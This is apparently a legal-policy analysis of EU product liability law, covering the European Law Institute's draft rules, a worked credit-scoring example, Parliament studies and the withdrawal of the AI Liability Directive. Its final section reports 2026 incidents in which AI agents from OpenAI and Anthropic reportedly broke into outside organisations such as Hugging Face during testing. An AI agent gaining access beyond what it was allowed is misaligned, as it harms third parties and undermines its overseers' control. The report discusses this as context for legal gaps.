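The EU mostly accepted requests to clarify the draft or keep existing protection, but mostly rejected requests that would have changed who could claim or who had to pay.

### Did ELI influence the result?

Six of these 17 requests succeeded in full, as did two of ELI's four criticisms of the development risk defence. This does not show that the EU acted because of ELI, since others wanted some of the same changes. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents its states, also asked for a clearer definition of "excessive difficulties", according to De Luca. BEUC and several academics welcomed the inclusion of software. BEUC also had a member on the ELI Draft's advisory committee, so the two organisations may have influenced each other.

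The Commission published its impact assessment with the proposal, before the European Law Institute (ELI) responded with its Feedback, so the assessment cannot show any effect of the Feedback. ELI's earlier papers could have influenced the Commission. ELI says that Dirk Staudenmeyer, of the Commission's justice department, and Mark Beamish, of its internal market department, praised its consultation response. But this is ELI's own account, and praise for a paper does not show that the Commission followed it.

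Many of the successful changes were already in the Council of the European Union's draft of May 2023, including those on software as a service, raw materials, non-material loss and importers. In a footnote, the Council said the change on importers was needed to avoid reducing the protection that the 1985 directive gave. ELI had made the same comparison with the 1985 directive, but the draft never mentions ELI, and any lawyer who read both definitions could have made that comparison.

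The clearest traces of the ELI Draft are in amendments proposed in the European Parliament. *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2022/0302(COD)*, on the parliamentary monitoring website Parltrack, lists 86 amendments by Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member who worked on the law for the Green group. Several closely resemble the ELI Draft. ELI's rule on breaches of safety law required that the breach increase the risk of "harm of the relevant type suffered by the victim" and that the risk materialise. Kolaja used almost the same words in an amendment on defects, with "injured person" in place of "victim". Like ELI, he also wanted the ten-year period to take account of the last update, or of an update that the manufacturer should have released to meet safety law. The amendments do not name ELI, but such specific similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence.

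Those passages did not make it into the final law. The phrase "expected lifespan" does appear in the ELI Draft, in one of Kolaja's amendments and in recital 30 of the 2024 Directive, but it is weak evidence of influence because the idea is obvious in product safety.

De Luca's briefing names ELI only when citing its 2021 paper, which suggested compulsory insurance or compensation funds. The EU did not make insurance compulsory, although Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes. The briefing also summarises arguments by "Koch et al.", so members of Parliament may have read the views of ELI's reporter without seeing them linked to ELI.

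There is therefore little evidence of ELI's influence. At least one member of Parliament probably worked from ELI's text, but none of these documents credits ELI with a provision that became law. ELI may still have had influence, because lawmakers seldom record where they found an argument.

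## One rule for all technologies, and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The European Law Institute agreed that people harmed by AI may find it hard to prove their case, but it questioned whether AI needed its own liability rules. It asked why these people should get "an extremely complex set of provisions" when people harmed by other equally complex and opaque technology got nothing.

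Suppose two drivers crash because software misjudged when to brake. One car's program used machine learning. Engineers wrote the other car's program by hand over 20 years, and nobody fully understands it any more. If both sued the manufacturers for negligence, the AI Liability Directive would have helped only the driver whose car used machine learning.

ELI preferred a single rule for all technologies in the Product Liability Directive. Under this rule, called "non-compliance liability" in this section, a company that broke a duty under product safety law or market surveillance law (the rules that authorities use to police products on sale) would have to compensate people for the resulting harm.

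The rule also addressed a gap unrelated to AI. The 1985 directive does not cover a company's failure to monitor its products after sale, so victims have to rely on national law, and their chances vary by country. ELI gave the example of an online marketplace that ignores an authority's order to remove an unsafe product. Under ELI's rule, a later buyer could claim against the marketplace even if it had never appeared to be the seller.

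### How non-compliance liability would have worked

Articles 11 and 12 of the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) set out the rule. In one of ELI's examples, a producer recalls an e-scooter because of faulty speed control, but a distributor keeps selling it. A claim against the distributor would depend on four conditions.

1. **A breached duty.** The distributor broke a duty under one of the safety laws listed in an annex, here the duty to stop selling a recalled product.
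2. **A protective purpose.** One of the duty's specific purposes is to prevent the type of harm that occurred. The duty to stop sales meets this condition. A manufacturer's duty to print its address on the product does not, because it mainly helps the authorities.
3. **An increased risk.** The breach specifically increased the risk of that type of harm, and the risk materialised. A rider injured because the scooter went too fast could claim. An owner whose property burned because the battery caught fire could not, since the recall had nothing to do with the battery.
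4. **A defect.** A defect in the product caused the damage.

The victim would have to prove the last three, with the same help on proof as under ELI's strict liability rules. On the first, the company would have to prove that it had complied. ELI argued that a victim could hardly prove that a producer had failed to monitor its products, whereas the producer should have records of its monitoring. Claimants might abuse this rule by demanding proof of compliance with irrelevant duties, to get at trade secrets or force a settlement, but ELI trusted national courts to stop them.

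A company could still avoid liability by proving that the harm would have happened even if it had complied, or that something beyond its control, which it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome, had prevented it from complying. ELI thought the second defence made the rule similar to liability for presumed fault.

Unlike ELI's strict liability rules, this one covered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage. For example, if a security flaw in software let thieves steal someone's cryptocurrency, the owner could claim for it. The rule allowed claims by companies as well as individuals.

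### The rejected borrower

ELI illustrated the rule with a credit-scoring system that turns out to reject an unusually high number of creditworthy people. Bank employees are supposed to oversee it, but 30% of them have difficulty understanding its limits and fail to intervene when they should. The AI Act requires the producer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to correct it if it does not conform, but the producer does nothing.

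Suppose the system rejects a florist who has always paid her debts, and nobody at the bank notices the mistake. She borrows elsewhere and pays €4,000 more in interest. ELI thought the producer might have to compensate such a customer if she could prove causation.

That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 100 people and the bank assigns their files to employees at random. The 30% of employees who misunderstand the system never intervene, so 30 rejections stand. If the others correct 80% of the mistakes they see, another 14 stand, making 44. If every employee had understood the system, only 20 would have stood. The producer's breach therefore accounts for 24 of the 44, or 55%. But if the well-informed employees correct only half of the mistakes, the breach accounts for 15 of 65, or 23%, and the producer could argue that the florist would probably have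 lost her loan anyway. Finding out who handled her application would help her more than these percentages.

Her position under the AILD would have been different in several ways:

| Issue | ELI's rule | AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she could sue | The producer | The producer or the bank |
| Breach of duty | The producer has to prove that it complied | She has to prove the breach, unless the defendant defied a disclosure order |
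| Defect | She has to prove one | Not required |
| Causation | She has to prove that the breach increased the risk and the risk materialised | The court might presume that the breach influenced the system's output |
| Pure economic loss | Covered | Covered only if national law covers it |

The AILD's presumption might not have helped her much, because poor oversight changes only the chance that someone corrects the score, not the score itself. The presumption covered human oversight duties, so the Commission must have expected breaches of them to count in some cases. But it did not intend the AILD to cover cases where the AI merely advised a person who then made the decision.

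The florist has no claim under the 2024 Directive, which does not cover pure economic loss. She would have to rely on other law, mainly national rules on fault. Germany, for example, compensates people for carelessly caused financial loss only in limited cases. The directive's limit also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable under the directive for harm to people but not for lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

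### Gaps in ELI's proposal

ELI called its draft "very tentative in nature", and the credit-scoring example exposes several gaps in it.

It is uncertain whether a wrong credit score is a defect. Article 7 of the ELI Draft defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a mistaken rejection does not endanger anyone's body or property. ELI did not mention this requirement when it presented the example, but its comments on Article 7 contain a possible answer. ELI wrote there that people are entitled to expect products to meet legal safety standards, and that a product that does not meet them is defective. Since ELI regarded the AI Act as a product safety law, a breach of the Act's oversight rules could make the system defective.

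The condition about the duty's purpose is a bigger obstacle. The AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a more expensive loan does not obviously harm any of these. The florist could reply that the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because it affects people's access to money and housing. But ELI described cover for harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as a further step lawmakers might choose to take. She might therefore recover nothing, because the duty was meant to protect her rights rather than her finances, and the rule did not cover harm to those rights.

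The bank would probably not be liable under ELI's rule, which applied to "economic operators", meaning companies with duties relating to the development, manufacture or supply of products. A bank that merely uses a scoring system does not supply it to anyone. A bank that built its own system and kept it in-house would probably not be liable either, because the ELI Draft covered only products made available on the market. The florist could still sue the bank under national law, but could not rely on the AILD.

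For the same reason, the rule did not cover harm done before a product is marketed. ELI's comments exclude products intended only for a controlled setting, such as a medical trial, and products stolen before their release. An AI system that causes damage during its developer's own tests would also fall outside the rule.

The rule was also less neutral between technologies than ELI suggested. If the bank used a complicated formula its staff had written by hand, the AI Act would not apply, and product safety law would probably impose no similar duty of oversight. The florist would have no breach to rely on. ELI's argument is much stronger for cars, toys and medical devices, which safety law covers with or without AI.

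The EU did not adopt non-compliance liability. Under the 2024 Directive, a breach of safety law does not by itself give the victim a claim.

### Two studies for the European Parliament

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) commissioned two studies while it was considering the AILD. The first partly agreed with ELI's position. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, recommended replacing the AI-only directive with a regulation on liability for software. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national implementing laws, and Hacker thought it would prevent the market from fragmenting. The proposed regulation would have removed the distinction between AI and other software, but not the one between software and other complex technology. Hacker also discussed combining fault-based with strict liability,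 and criticised the Commission for abridging its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability.

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, agreed with ELI that the AILD was too complicated but preferred strict liability for high-risk AI. The study compared four options:

- withdrawing the AILD, which would leave member states to develop conflicting rules
- keeping it as it was, which Bertolini considered even worse because it would also obstruct better legislation later
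- adding a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI, which would be an acceptable second best
- adopting strict liability for high-risk AI, the best option

The third option resembles ELI's rule, since Bertolini wanted an objective concept of fault aligned with the AI Act. But it would have applied only to AI, the kind of limit ELI objected to.

Bertolini argued for strict liability on the grounds that it is hard to reconstruct what happened. In one of the study's examples, a man with bionic arms drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Bertolini argued that holding all these parties jointly liable would not solve the problem, because some of them may have had nothing to do with the accident, and the extra cost of insuring them all would deter useful technology. He therefore favoured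 making a single operator liable, the one that controls the system and benefits from it. That operator would pay first and then recover money from others where it could.

In the florist's case, the operator would probably be the bank, the company she dealt with. If the law covered financial loss, she would not have to prove a defect, a breach of duty or what the employee had understood. This is much simpler than either ELI's rule or the AILD. But the bank would pay even if it had done everything right, and it might respond by lending less or charging more. Bertolini expected companies to manage such costs through insurance and prices.

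### How the Commission withdrew the proposal

The study containing Bertolini's advice appeared on 24 July 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission had decided to withdraw the AILD eight days earlier.

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act and resumed it after the European Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. The member states had meanwhile held only preliminary discussions in a Council working party. When JURI debated the proposal on 5 December 2024, its members disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules.

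Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, was in charge of the proposal in JURI. In *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, another account of a debate, Stieffatre quoted him as saying that the EU had "27 different liability laws" and could perhaps combine them. But he was ready to consider dropping the proposal if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

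In its 2025 work programme, published on 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the AILD among the proposals it intended to withdraw, because it foresaw no agreement on it. The Commission left open whether it would propose something else later.

In Parliament, JURI continued its work on the AILD, with a draft report planned for June 2025 and votes for early 2026. IMCO, the internal market and consumer protection committee, published an opinion in May that called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked JURI to propose rejecting it. Outside Parliament, insurers supported the withdrawal and civil society groups opposed it. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*, they asked it to include an updated version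 of the directive in its next package of digital legislation.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and announced it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. The Commission's notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), lists more than 30 proposals, some over ten years old. On 3 December JURI voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

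The Commission withdrew the AILD because it predicted that Parliament and the Council would not agree on it. Neither had adopted a negotiating position, so they had not yet failed to agree, and Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. Still, IMCO's opinion and the disagreement within JURI suggest that the prediction was reasonable.

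Some critics suspect that the Commission gave in to US pressure. On the day it published the work programme, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. The timing is weak evidence, since the Commission must have prepared the programme before the speech, though it could have been responding to earlier pressure. The Commission presented the withdrawal as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

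### Calls for revival in 2026

Incidents involving AI agents put liability back on the agenda in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents had reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in the podcast that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection from such experiments.

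Neither ELI's rule nor the 2024 Directive would have given Hugging Face a claim if the agents were still unreleased test versions. The AILD covered claims by companies and did not expressly require the system to be on the market, but Hugging Face would still have had to show that OpenAI was at fault. Much of the AI Act does not apply to testing before release, so Hugging Face might have had to show that OpenAI breached a duty in national law.

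Members had asked the Commission about reviving the AILD in written question E-10-2026-003743, and it came up again in a plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development, and urged the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

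Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook and that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet". But the centre-right was divided. Voss, from the same party group as Kokalari, proposed international inspections of AI along with liability requirements.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the AILD but had met "a big reluctance by the Council" and had not expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, contrasted this with an earlier interview with Benifei, who had pointed out that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims. Benifei also said that victims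 still struggled to prove fault and causation, especially when AI systems make decisions autonomously.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and to fine them. In late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Even if the Commission fines the companies, the organisations that the agents broke into will have to seek compensation under national law.
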